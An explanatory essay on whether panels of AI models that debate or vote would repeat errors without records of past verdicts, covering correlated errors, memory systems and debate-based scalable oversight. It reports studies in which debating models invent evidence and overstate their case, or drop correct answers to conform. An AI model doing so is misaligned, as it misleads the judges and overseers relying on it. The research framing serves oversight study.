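# Institutional memory in AI debate and committees: whether records of past verdicts and dissents prevent repeated errors

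## What institutional memory means for a panel of AI models

Institutional memory is the set of records from past deliberations that people or machines consult in later ones, such as a court's law reports or a hospital's case files. Groups of AI models now do some of the work of courts and committees. A developer puts the same question to several models, lets them argue, and takes one decision from the result. A panel is any group of models or people whose views are combined into one decision, and a verdict is its decision on one case. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 papers on debates among models. The panels in those papers diagnose patients, look for flaws in software, sort fake news from genuine and grade the output of other models, though most of the research still uses general-knowledge and mathematics tests.

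Nearly all of these panels begin each case without a record of earlier ones. To see the harm this could do, suppose an online shop has a panel of three models decide 1,000 refund requests by majority vote. In 950 of them, the answer follows from plain facts. The other 50 depend on one clause in the shop's terms, which allows returns within 30 days of delivery. The models tend to misread it, counting from the day of purchase. A customer who bought a kettle on 1 March, received it on 9 March and sent it back on 4 April meets the deadline, because only 26 days have passed since delivery. A model that counts from the purchase gets 34 days and refuses the refund.

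The customer may appeal to a human supervisor, who reads the clause correctly and pays. That ruling is an outcome signal, meaning later information about whether a verdict was right. But it can affect the next request of the same kind only if somebody stores it and shows it to the panel.

### Why each case starts from nothing

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training sets the numbers in it, called parameters or weights, and developers then usually leave them fixed. To use the model, a program sends it some text, called the prompt, and the model computes how probable each possible continuation is. Computing an answer doesn't change the weights. Each such use of the model is an inference call, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that "every inference call begins from scratch."

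Ordinary chatbots seem to remember what the user wrote a minute ago because, in the basic arrangement, the program behind the chat sends the whole conversation again at every turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes this arrangement. It also notes that a developer can write Claude's earlier replies, and the model will continue from them. An optional feature, still in testing, lets Anthropic store the conversation, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request.

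The same holds for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent that settles a difficult customer request today "starts from zero" when the request comes back tomorrow, write Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) in *Learning on the Job*. If the weights stay fixed, anything the system learns has to arrive through its input, and *Memento-Skills* (2026) bases its design on this point. The three models on the refund panel are therefore as likely to misread the clause on the four-hundredth request as on the first.

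### Debates, transcripts and records

Panels of models reach verdicts in two main ways. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own over several rounds, and then vote or agree on a final answer. In judge-mediated debate, two models argue opposite sides, and a human or AI judge decides which is right. The refund panel uses multi-agent debate. With judge-mediated debate instead, one model would argue that the shop owes the kettle buyer a refund, another would argue that it doesn't, and a clerk or a third model would decide.

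Motger and colleagues call both "multi-agent debate" and divide the designs they found by who makes the final decision. The group decides in 52.3% of them and a designated model in 39.1%; most of the rest mix the two or leave open who decides. The designated-model category is broader than judge-mediated debate because it also includes moderators who summarize a discussion among many members.

This difference affects how a past case can be introduced. Members of a voting panel can all read it before they give their first answers, or only after they have committed to them. In a judge-mediated debate, the judge can read it directly, or a debater can cite it in support of one side and leave the judge to decide whether it applies. In either setting, a precedent is a past case shown to those deciding a new one.

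Within a single debate, the controlling program copies the earlier arguments into each round's prompts so that every model can respond to them. This running text is the transcript, and after the verdict the program discards it or files it in a log that nobody opens again. A record is what someone keeps of a past case for later use: its facts, the verdict, the reasons, any dissent (a view that differs from the verdict, with its reasons), and the outcome once it is known. For the kettle case, it might give the three dates, the refusal, the count of 34 days, the objection of one member who counted 26, and the supervisor's reversal. A stored transcript can supply material for a record, but it is part of institutional memory only if later panels consult it.

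Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, reserve the term "shared institutional memory" for lasting decisions and lessons that should affect more than one agent. They distinguish it from an agent's private notes on its own role, archives that agents may search without treating the contents as settled, and the temporary state of a project. They keep private notes separate because agents that share everything come to resemble one another and make the same mistakes. That is a problem for a panel, whose value depends on members who can disagree.

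### The life of a record

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a stored memory into ten stages, and *WorldMemArena* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four. Five steps are enough for a panel's records: write, store, retrieve, use and correct. A record can fail at any of them.

Writing to memory means deciding what to keep and when to save it. If the refund system records its decision straight after the vote, a wrong refusal looks the same in the record as a right one. Tablan and colleagues avoid this in Spark, the memory system they tested, by letting the agent save a lesson only after a task has ended and feedback has come in, so that it doesn't save a confident mistake made halfway through.

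The amount of detail in the feedback makes a large difference. In one experiment, Mistral Large, an open-weight model, attempted 97 banking customer-service tasks four times each. It succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% when it wrote its own lessons after learning only whether it had succeeded at each task, and 17.0% when it also received the correct solution after a failure. The supervisor in the refund shop can similarly send back just "reversed", or "reversed, because the 30 days run from delivery".

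Storing means arranging and condensing what the system has written. Spark files each lesson under a question that a future agent might ask mid-task, and it merges duplicates. A summary can lose the date or source that a later reader needs to check it, as Ding and colleagues point out. Retrieval means choosing which stored records to show in a new case. A search by similar wording would return old kettle requests for a new kettle request, when the useful precedent may be a case about a lamp that arrived late. Liu and colleagues therefore ask whether retrieved records contain the evidence needed for the decision, as well as whether they resemble the question.

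A model can retrieve the right record and still fail to use it, or use it after it has gone out of date. Liu and colleagues tested several kinds of memory system on 461 long tasks, scoring each step separately, and found that storing more correct memories did not guarantee better answers. This is a reason to distrust claims for a memory system that are based on how much it stores or how well it retrieves records.

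Correction is the last step and the least studied. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works by the stages each one touches. Of these, 269 deal with retrieval and 200 with writing, but only 27 with rollback, which means undoing the decisions that a bad record caused. Cuadros and colleagues describe a system in which three false but plausible entries sat in an automatic memory file until a later audit. They give no error rate because nobody had checked all the other entries. They recommend marking a false record as superseded and linking it to its replacement. Deleting the false record would also remove the evidence that the panel once made that mistake.

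The five steps form a loop, because verdicts determine what the system writes to memory, and those records shape later verdicts. One bad write can therefore spoil the memory store for many steps afterwards, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026). In the refund shop, a saved refusal with the reason "34 days, out of time" would be a precedent for the mistake the shop wants to stop.

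### Three forms a past case can take

In the simplest form, the system finds an old case and places it, whole or shortened, in the prompt before the new one. The panel members see the facts of the old case and can judge for themselves how far it applies, but they have to repeat that comparison every time, and each old case takes up room in a prompt of limited length.

The second form is a written rule, such as "If the request turns on the 30-day limit, count from the delivery date." It too reaches the model through the prompt, but it already states the general lesson. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes a progression from raw logs, to reflections on them, to rules drawn from groups of similar cases. However, one of the methods compared in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) can create a rule from a single lesson. Such a rule is quick to make, but it may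 reflect a coincidence. It can also be applied too broadly. For example, the refund rule above would give the wrong deadline under a warranty clause whose 30 days run from purchase.

The third form is a change in the weights. The developer trains the model further on past cases, after which it needs no reminder in the prompt. Tablan and colleagues list the costs: training equipment, the risk that the model loses other abilities, and a fresh round of evaluation and safety checks for every update. Correction also becomes harder. Memory outside the model is usually readable and open to editing, as *Learning to Remember* (2026) notes, whereas nobody can strike one refund case out of a set of weights with a pen. (Some researchers are also developing latent memory, which compresses text into numerical codes for the model to process directly, as in *NextMem* (2026); people cannot read those codes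 either.)

Text has a further advantage for panels made up of different models, because every member can read the same rule, while retraining one member leaves the others unchanged. When Mistral Large used the store of rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had built up, its success rate on the banking tasks rose from 6.4% to 28.9%. Sonnet's rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% when it used the store built up by the much weaker Mistral. Tablan and colleagues work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, and they tested single agents, not panels, but their result does show that written lessons can be useful to a model that did not write them.

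### How many debate systems keep records

Very few published panel designs have institutional memory. Motger and colleagues found 151 distinct designs in the 141 papers they reviewed and noted what panel members can see in each. The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the members can draw on | Share of designs |
|---|---|
| The current debate only | 94.7% |
| Outside knowledge, such as medical guidelines | 6.0% |
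| Information kept from earlier debates | 2.7% |
| Earlier debates trained into the weights | 2.0% |

The 2.7% is four papers, three of which the survey also lists under changed weights. Mohan and colleagues (2025) trained models towards less toxic text, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used debate transcripts as training material, and Yang and colleagues (2025) combined debate with a lasting log of errors. Only the fourth, Sato's 2024 work on generative agents for innovation, keeps earlier material without also training on it. Looking up medical guidelines is not institutional memory, because guidelines don't record the panel's own verdicts.

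These figures cover research papers found up to July 2025, not the systems companies run in practice. They also leave out MeMAD, a system that stores past debates for reuse. Researchers mostly test debate on sets of unrelated questions, and self-contained debates are easier to reproduce and compare, which could account for some of the 94.7%. Motger and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the field settled on self-contained debates by convention, without systematically comparing them with the alternatives. The small number of systems with memory is therefore not evidence that memory fails.

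### Errors that vary and errors that return

Whether the lack of records does any harm depends on the kind of error a panel makes. Random error varies from run to run. A model deciding on the kettle might misread 9 March as 19 March once and get it right on the next attempt. Systematic error returns on the same kind of case, as when the models count from the purchase date whenever the clause comes up. A majority vote removes much of the random error but can leave systematic error in place. A panel has a shared misconception when most members start from the same wrong answer, and it makes a repeated error when it gives the same kind of wrong verdict again on the same kind of case.

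The banking experiment gives a rough idea of how the two kinds mix. Without memory, but with a search tool over about 700 policy documents, Claude Sonnet 5 failed 57 of the 97 tasks on all four attempts, passed about 11 on all four, and varied on the other 29 or so. If its errors had been purely random and every task equally hard, far fewer tasks would have had the same result on all four attempts.

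The 57 is still too high as a count of systematic errors. An agent with a one-in-five chance of success on a task will fail four times in a row about 41% of the time, just by chance. The scores also show only that the agent failed, so it may have gone wrong in a different way on each attempt.

The results were more telling when the agent could keep lessons. With a correct solution supplied after each failure, Sonnet passed 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth, while the agent without memory stayed about level. Tablan and colleagues also report that memory rescued 28 of the 57 hopeless tasks, but that somewhat overstates its benefit, because four fresh attempts without memory would have rescued a few of them too. The rise from round to round does not have this weakness. It suggests that many of the failures happened because the agent lacked information it could have been given,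 which is also the refund panel's problem with its clause. However, the agent saw the same tasks each round and always received correct feedback, advantages that a panel often lacks.

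## Why a panel without records can repeat an error

### What a majority vote removes and what it leaves

Suppose that each of the three models on the refund panel decides an ordinary request correctly 90% of the time, and that the models err independently. The majority is right when all three models are right (0.9³ = 0.729) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243), which adds up to 97.2%. Now suppose that each model is right only 30% of the time on the clause that the models tend to misread. The majority is then right 21.6% of the time (0.027 + 0.189), which is less often than any single model.

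| Requests | Wrong with one model | Wrong with a majority of three | Wrong with a majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 ordinary | 95 | 27 | 1 |
| 50 on the clause | 35 | 39 | 45 |

Voting amplifies whichever answer each member is more likely to give, as described by the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The clause accounts for 5% of the requests, but it accounts for about 60% of the wrong verdicts with three members and nearly all of them with nine.

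The calculation does not include the number of requests the panel has already decided. If the next thousand requests include another 50 on the clause, the panel should get about 39 of those wrong too, even if the supervisor has reversed all of the first 39.

### Errors that models share

The calculation treats the models as independent within each kind of request, but across all thousand requests their errors are correlated, because all three do badly on the same 50. A developer who tested one model on the full mix would find it right 87% of the time. If the developer then assumed independence, they would predict about 46 wrong verdicts from a majority of three, when the true figure is 66.

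Correlation within the ordinary requests would add more errors. If the three models in effect shared one judgment on half of these requests and judged independently on the other half, the panel's errors on them would rise from 27 to about 61. Adding members whose judgments are correlated in the same way could not bring that number below 47.

Language models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also between pairs of individually accurate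 models. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both missed.

These figures describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong, but a refund panel has only one wrong answer to choose. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) is a closer match. It studied AI systems that grade essays, chat replies and other texts. It took the 84 most confident errors of Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no reasoning, and examined how three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had graded the same items. The language models repeated Jev's wrong grade in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of this overlap may come from debatable marking, since human raters had disagreed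 on most of those items. Pooling the graders into a jury never reliably beat the most accurate single grader.

Other results are more favorable to mixed panels. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models look for mistakes in text written by GPT-4. They calculated that an ideal judge, who sided with the correct model whenever either was right, would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model of the pair. The reduction was larger when the models came from different companies. So swapping in another company's model is worth trying for the refund shop, but it helps with the clause only if the new model reads the clause differently.

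### Why a wrong majority grows stronger in discussion

In about 22 of the 39 wrong clause verdicts, one member reads the clause correctly but is outvoted two to one. Letting the members talk seems like an obvious way to fix these errors, since the dissenter can point out that only 26 days have passed since delivery.

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, explain why this often fails. They treat a model as first inferring some underlying idea, which they call a latent concept and write as θ, and then answering from it. In the refund case there are two candidates: "count from purchase" and "count from delivery". The probability of a model's next answer is then proportional to a sum over the candidates:

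Σ P(answer | θ) × P(question | θ) × P(θ) × [P(peer 1's answer | θ) × P(peer 2's answer | θ) × …]

The part before the square brackets is what the model would answer alone, which reflects its prior, the leaning it learned in training. The part in brackets is the influence of the answers it has read, including its own from the previous round.

Some invented numbers show how the two parts combine. Suppose a model favours counting from purchase, the wrong reading, by 7 to 3. Suppose also that refusals are four times as likely from models that count from purchase as from those that count from delivery, and that payments are four times as likely from models that count from delivery. After the model reads two refusals and one payment, its odds become 7 × 4 × 4 to 3 × 4, or 28 to 3, which is a 90% probability for the wrong reading. If the dissenter switches to refusal, the next round contains three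 refusals and the probability passes 99%. A correct majority would shift the odds towards delivery, but correct majorities are rarer on this clause.

The brackets hold one factor for each answer, so three refusals that come from one misreading count as three pieces of evidence. To bring the others back to even odds, the dissenter's message would have to be about 37 times as likely under the correct reading as under the misreading, because it must cancel the refusals and the models' own leaning. Estornell and Liu prove that, as similar answers multiply, the idea behind them outweighs the question and comes to determine the next answer. They also prove that expected accuracy falls as more members start with the same misconception. They add that more members are unlikely to help, because models learn from much the same data.

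One experiment gave models 11 answers to read and varied how many of them matched a chosen target. The more often the target appeared, the more likely the models were to repeat it. The experiment used only GPT-3.5 and three small open models, all now old. The theory also makes the strong simplification that once a model has settled on an idea, neither the question nor the other answers affect what it writes.

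Estornell and Liu's remedies work inside a single debate, for example by removing near-duplicate answers between rounds. On school-level questions, a single GPT-3.5 model reached 73% accuracy, while six copies reached 74% in ordinary debate and 79% with the remedies. Removing duplicates weakens the peers' influence but doesn't change each member's leaning. A correct past ruling could shift that leaning as well, and *Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses stored debates to adjust both parts of the formula.

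### Whether discussion adds anything to a vote

Debate among several models often beats a single model, but the debate ends in a vote, and the vote alone might explain the gain. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this with five copies of a model answering questions from seven test sets. It compared a vote on their first answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of discussion. For Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72%, the best of nine debate set-ups 74%, and the vote without discussion 77%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%.

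To explain this, they model each member's belief much like an urn of colored balls. Suppose a refund model's urn holds three balls marked "delivery" and seven marked "purchase". The model answers by drawing a ball, and after each round it adds a matching ball for each answer it has read. Three members with such urns will draw an average of 0.9 "delivery" answers per round. The expected share of "delivery" balls in the next round is therefore (3 + 0.9) ÷ 13, or 30%, the same as before. If all three draw "purchase", the share drops to 23%, and if all three draw "delivery", it rises to 46%, but these changes cancel on average. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale. In this model, discussion alone does not raise a member's expected accuracy.

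The theorem is about the average member, but the shop cares about the panel's verdict. If discussion only converted everyone to the first majority's view, the average member's accuracy would rise from 90% to 97.2% on ordinary requests and fall from 30% to 21.6% on the clause. The urn model rules out both changes, while Estornell and Liu's account gives reason to expect them. But even with these changes, the verdict on every request would match the first vote. Under either account, the panel gains nothing by discussing a request instead of voting immediately.

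How well the result applies to real panels depends on its assumptions. One is that each member's belief matches the average of the beliefs it reads. This holds when members are identical and all see one another's answers, but Choi and colleagues show that it can fail when three members are arranged in a line and each sees only its neighbors. When they gave the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate reached 84% accuracy on medical questions, slightly above the 82% from voting, but stayed well below voting on school mathematics.

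The urn model also assumes that members only count answers. Language models read arguments, and debate can help if correct arguments persuade more often than wrong ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected accuracy rises if members state their confidence and tend to be more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar result for models trained to criticize one another's answers well. A third assumption is that there is a fixed list of possible answers. This suits a choice between paying and refusing but not creative writing, as *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out.

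Accuracy sometimes fell during discussion. On formal logic questions, the members' average accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over the rounds. On simple arithmetic, Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time before discussion and 67% after three rounds. The 512-token answer limit may have caused some of that drop (a token is a word or part of one). When another group reused the set-up with a newer Qwen model, the limit cut off 28% to 50% of responses before the final answer.

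So neutrality describes the average better than it describes any one task. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) support the broader finding in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*. They tested five debate methods on nine test sets and found no consistent advantage over simpler single-model methods.

In one variant of Choi and colleagues' experiments that is especially relevant to records, the program locked in any correct answer a member produced, so that peers could not talk the member out of it. After five rounds this raised Qwen's average from 71% to 83%, well above the plain vote. Nobody could use the method on a live case, because it requires knowing the right answer in advance. But it shows how much debate can gain from reliable information about which answer is right, and in the refund shop that information arrives only after a case closes. Two practical substitutes, in which members held to or copied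 the majority, beat ordinary debate but not the plain vote, and on the misread clause they would hold the panel to the wrong answer.

### More agreement, including on wrong answers

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, added a control that earlier work had mostly lacked. Three copies of a model debated questions about knowledge, moral judgment and safety for three rounds. In a parallel run, the same three reconsidered their answers, also for three rounds, without seeing one another's. Any difference between the runs therefore comes from communication rather than extra thinking time.

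Compared with a vote on the first answers, debate raised accuracy from 88.0% to 89.2% for Qwen3.5-9B and by the same 1.2 points for Gemma-4-E4B. Llama-3.1-8B gained half a point, which could be chance. But in every model, all three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after separate reconsideration. This happened on 9.8% of questions against 6.6% for Qwen and 19.2% against 11.8% for Llama, while Gemma's rate was 3.6 points higher after debate. When the first majority was wrong, debate ended in unanimous error 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama without communication.

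Batra and colleagues measure this loss of independence as a number of effective voters. For three members whose correctness has correlation ρ, the number is 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ), which is 3 when they err independently and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the members had first disagreed, panels had between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when members worked alone. A unanimous verdict after such a debate is therefore worth roughly one independent opinion, though a supervisor may count it as three. If the refund system saves only the final count, it may record the kettle refusal as three to nil and omit that one member had counted 26 days.

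The written reasons may also mislead. The researchers made each model answer just after it had read what its peers had written, before it wrote any reasoning. During debate, 65% of Qwen's answer changes were already in place at that point, compared with 22% when the model reconsidered alone. Much of the reasoning that followed therefore elaborated on a choice the model had already made, which weakens any record that relies on a panel's stated reasons.

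All three models are small, and each panel consisted of copies of one model, so the sizes of these effects may not hold for larger or mixed panels. Their direction fits other work. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) predicts that a group settles on a shared bias once the pull to conform passes a threshold set by the models' initial bias and the randomness in their answers. Its examples include investment advice and panels that grade other models' output.

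### Conditions under which debate helps

Chen and colleagues trace many failures to the goal debaters are given. In their error-finding task, pairs of models told to reach agreement outperformed both members working alone only when the two had similar ability. When one model was stronger, the pair scored near the average of the two, because the stronger model gave up correct judgments to reach consensus. Competitive debate, in which the models took opposite sides and tried to persuade a judge, did worse. For four of the six pairs, it scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model alone, on a scale that mainly rewards finding every error. Debaters also invented evidence and overstated their case.

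In a third arrangement, a judge also made the decision, but the debaters were asked to supply evidence the other had missed and to concede correct points. Only this arrangement had a higher average than the stronger single model. Mixed panels can therefore gain from discussion if a member has useful information and the procedure keeps it available until the decision. In the refund shop, this would help with the 22 split cases, but it could do little for the roughly 17 in which all three members misread the clause, because none of them has the correct reading.

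### What forgetting prevents

A panel without records also loses its bad verdicts, so a wrong refusal on the twelfth request has no effect on the thirteenth. Many of the panel's 27 ordinary errors are accidents, such as misreading a date. If a similar request arrives the next day, the panel has its usual 97.2% chance of getting it right. If the system had stored the accidental refusal and shown it as a precedent, the panel might have followed it and repeated the error.

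Memory can make a capable system worse. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) analyzes tasks that an agent completed three times out of three without memory and then failed with it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme decline in *DeepEdu-F*, where an agent could add lessons to a written playbook but never revise or delete them. Its accuracy on a financial labeling task peaked at 57% after 150 training steps and fell to 7% after 1,000, when the playbook held 919 entries. Most of the final failures were missing or wrongly formatted answers, so the volume of advice seems to have interfered with the task instructions, whether or not the individual lessons were true.

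How much forgetting protects a panel from repeating an error depends on how much of the error is random. In the grading study, Rao and Callison-Burch ran Jev five times over a set of chemistry answers, and only about 3% of its verdicts changed between runs. Two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same grade on 71 of 82 items. Graders this stable would repeat most of their wrong verdicts if given the same items again, even without a record of the earlier verdicts. Systems that sample their answers more randomly would benefit more from forgetting.

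### Counting repeated errors across a stream of cases

The debate experiments described above score each question separately, so they show that models share errors but not how often a panel repeats its own. Nguyen and colleagues made the closest direct measurement, following one agent through 500 financial calculation tasks, of which it failed 142. They compared each failure's description and diagnosed cause with those of later failures, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. By that measure, 115 of the 142 (81%) resembled at least one later failure, 73 at least five, and 17 at least twenty.

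The errors recurred often, but this does not show what happens to a panel without records. The agent worked alone, and it added lessons to its playbook throughout, so the errors recurred despite a form of memory. The tasks were also very similar, and Nguyen and colleagues do not say how many failures would pass the similarity test by chance.

No equivalent count has turned up for a panel of models that starts each case afresh. To produce one, researchers would sort cases by kind and compare the error rate after an earlier wrong verdict of the same kind with the overall error rate. In the refund example, these would be about 78% and 7%. The gap would show that errors cluster, but not that missing records cause them, because the clause is hard for these models whatever happened before. To test for that cause, researchers would have to run the same stream of cases twice, once with the supervisor's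 rulings available to the panel and once without.

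## What debate-based oversight achieves when every debate starts afresh

A debate before a judge could treat the refund clause differently from a vote, because the verdict depends on the arguments and not on how many models start from each reading. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed such debates as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers call methods with this aim scalable oversight. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, but ratings become a poor guide once people can't tell good answers from bad ones. A person who can't find the flaw in an answer may still recognize it when a rival system points it out.

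### Why a weak judge might be enough

In the simplest version of debate, two debaters each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater proposes a vacation in Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only the points in dispute, not every fact about both places.

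The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical matter that could turn out differently in different settings. They also use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to show how far a weak judge could reach if the debaters played perfectly. Let H be a judge that can do only fast calculations, and let q be the question. With one advocate, the judge can accept an answer if there is some supporting statement x that passes its check:

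∃x H(q, x)

With an opponent, x must pass the check whatever reply y the opponent makes:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀). If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows in the same way, however long it takes.

For example, suppose one debater, Alice, says that there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the judge can only add numbers and check whether a single number is prime. If the other debater, Bob, disputes the total, Alice must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob picks that half to dispute next. After about 20 such splits, they are arguing about a single number, which the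 judge can check.

The proof assumes that the judge gets this last small step right. A debate about the kettle could quickly narrow to whether the 30 days run from purchase or from delivery. If the judge misreads the clause as the panel did, narrowing the debate to that question won't prevent the error, and the next debate will repeat it.

Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game. They note that debaters could use information from past debates, but argue that this wouldn't change the best strategy in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. That argument applies to ideal debaters and leaves open whether an imperfect judge would make fewer mistakes with a record of earlier verdicts.

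The proposal does use past verdicts in one place. Because human time is scarce, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human judge's decisions and letting it judge most debates. Such a model would hold past verdicts in its weights and would also learn the judge's habitual mistakes. They propose to check it by showing the same debate to the model and to a human. This would reveal where the two differ, but it would miss cases where both are wrong.

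### People gain more consistently than AI judges

In experiments in 2024, debate helped judges who could not see the text the debaters were quoting, but it did not consistently beat letting a judge answer directly when nothing was hidden. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. In one pair, the true statement was that US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s limited an existing market, and the false one was that it supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again after it.

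| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 has a p-value of 0.068, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so it could be due to chance. The paper's title is therefore somewhat stronger than its results, in which one AI judge clearly improved, one small model clearly got worse, and the rest are uncertain. The AI judges also had less room to improve, because they probably knew many of the facts from training, whereas Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of the people to start with a false general belief about the topic.

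The low starting point also makes the human gain harder to interpret. People who lost faith in a wrong belief and guessed would have risen from 41% to about 50%, so debate may have taught participants less than the 16-point rise suggests. In a comparison group that used consultancy, where a single AI adviser argues for one statement, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Combining several people's verdicts worked better. A majority vote after the debate was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3%. When human judges discussed the debate before giving a final answer, their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after). In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with true or false beliefs written into their prompts, requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When the copies discussed without having to agree, the only judge with the right answer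 gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, such judges gave up right answers 18.7% of the time and corrected wrong ones 25.8% of the time.

One condition comes close to testing whether a lesson carries over from case to case. After a debate on one statement, people answered a different question on the same general topic, and 58.4% got it right, about the same as in the group that answered on the debated statement itself. However, the margin of error runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the rate expected from guessing, and nobody had told these people which side of the debate was right.

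### When one critique is enough

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied a format closer to quality control. One model wrote a solution, a second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In the comparison format, the first model defended its solution with no critic.

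They scored judges by macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. If 70% of solutions were correct, a judge that approved everything would be right 70% of the time but would score only 0.41. The table gives changes in hundredths of this score. Its last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarizing what the debaters had written.

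| Debater and judge | Task | Change with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

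With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this smaller figure the safer estimate. In the three pairs that gained, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters in training because approving a wrong solution teaches a model to produce more like it.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the pairs that gained, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged, so a single independent critique achieved nearly the same result with less computation. On the programming problems, having a second model defend its own solution did not have the same effect, which suggests that the benefit came from the criticism and not just from the additional text.

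In the pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking for itself after reading the critique. These two conditions plausibly explain the gains, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. A past ruling might help a judge under similar conditions. The supervisor's ruling on the refund clause, like a critique, gives the judge information it lacks, but it would be useful only if it were more likely to be right than the judge and the judge checked whether it fit the new case.

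### Judges with beliefs of their own

People bring opinions to a debate, and an oversight method has to work despite them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical views. The participants judged claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides with scientific sources. In others, one copy argued for a single side, which was correct half the time. Participants could ask questions in both formats.

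Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 sessions, while consultancy, which uses a single adviser, left it roughly level (61.4% before and 60.0% after). When the single adviser was wrong and the judge had started out right, about half of the judges abandoned the correct answer. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 points for skeptics, though the 5-point difference could be chance.

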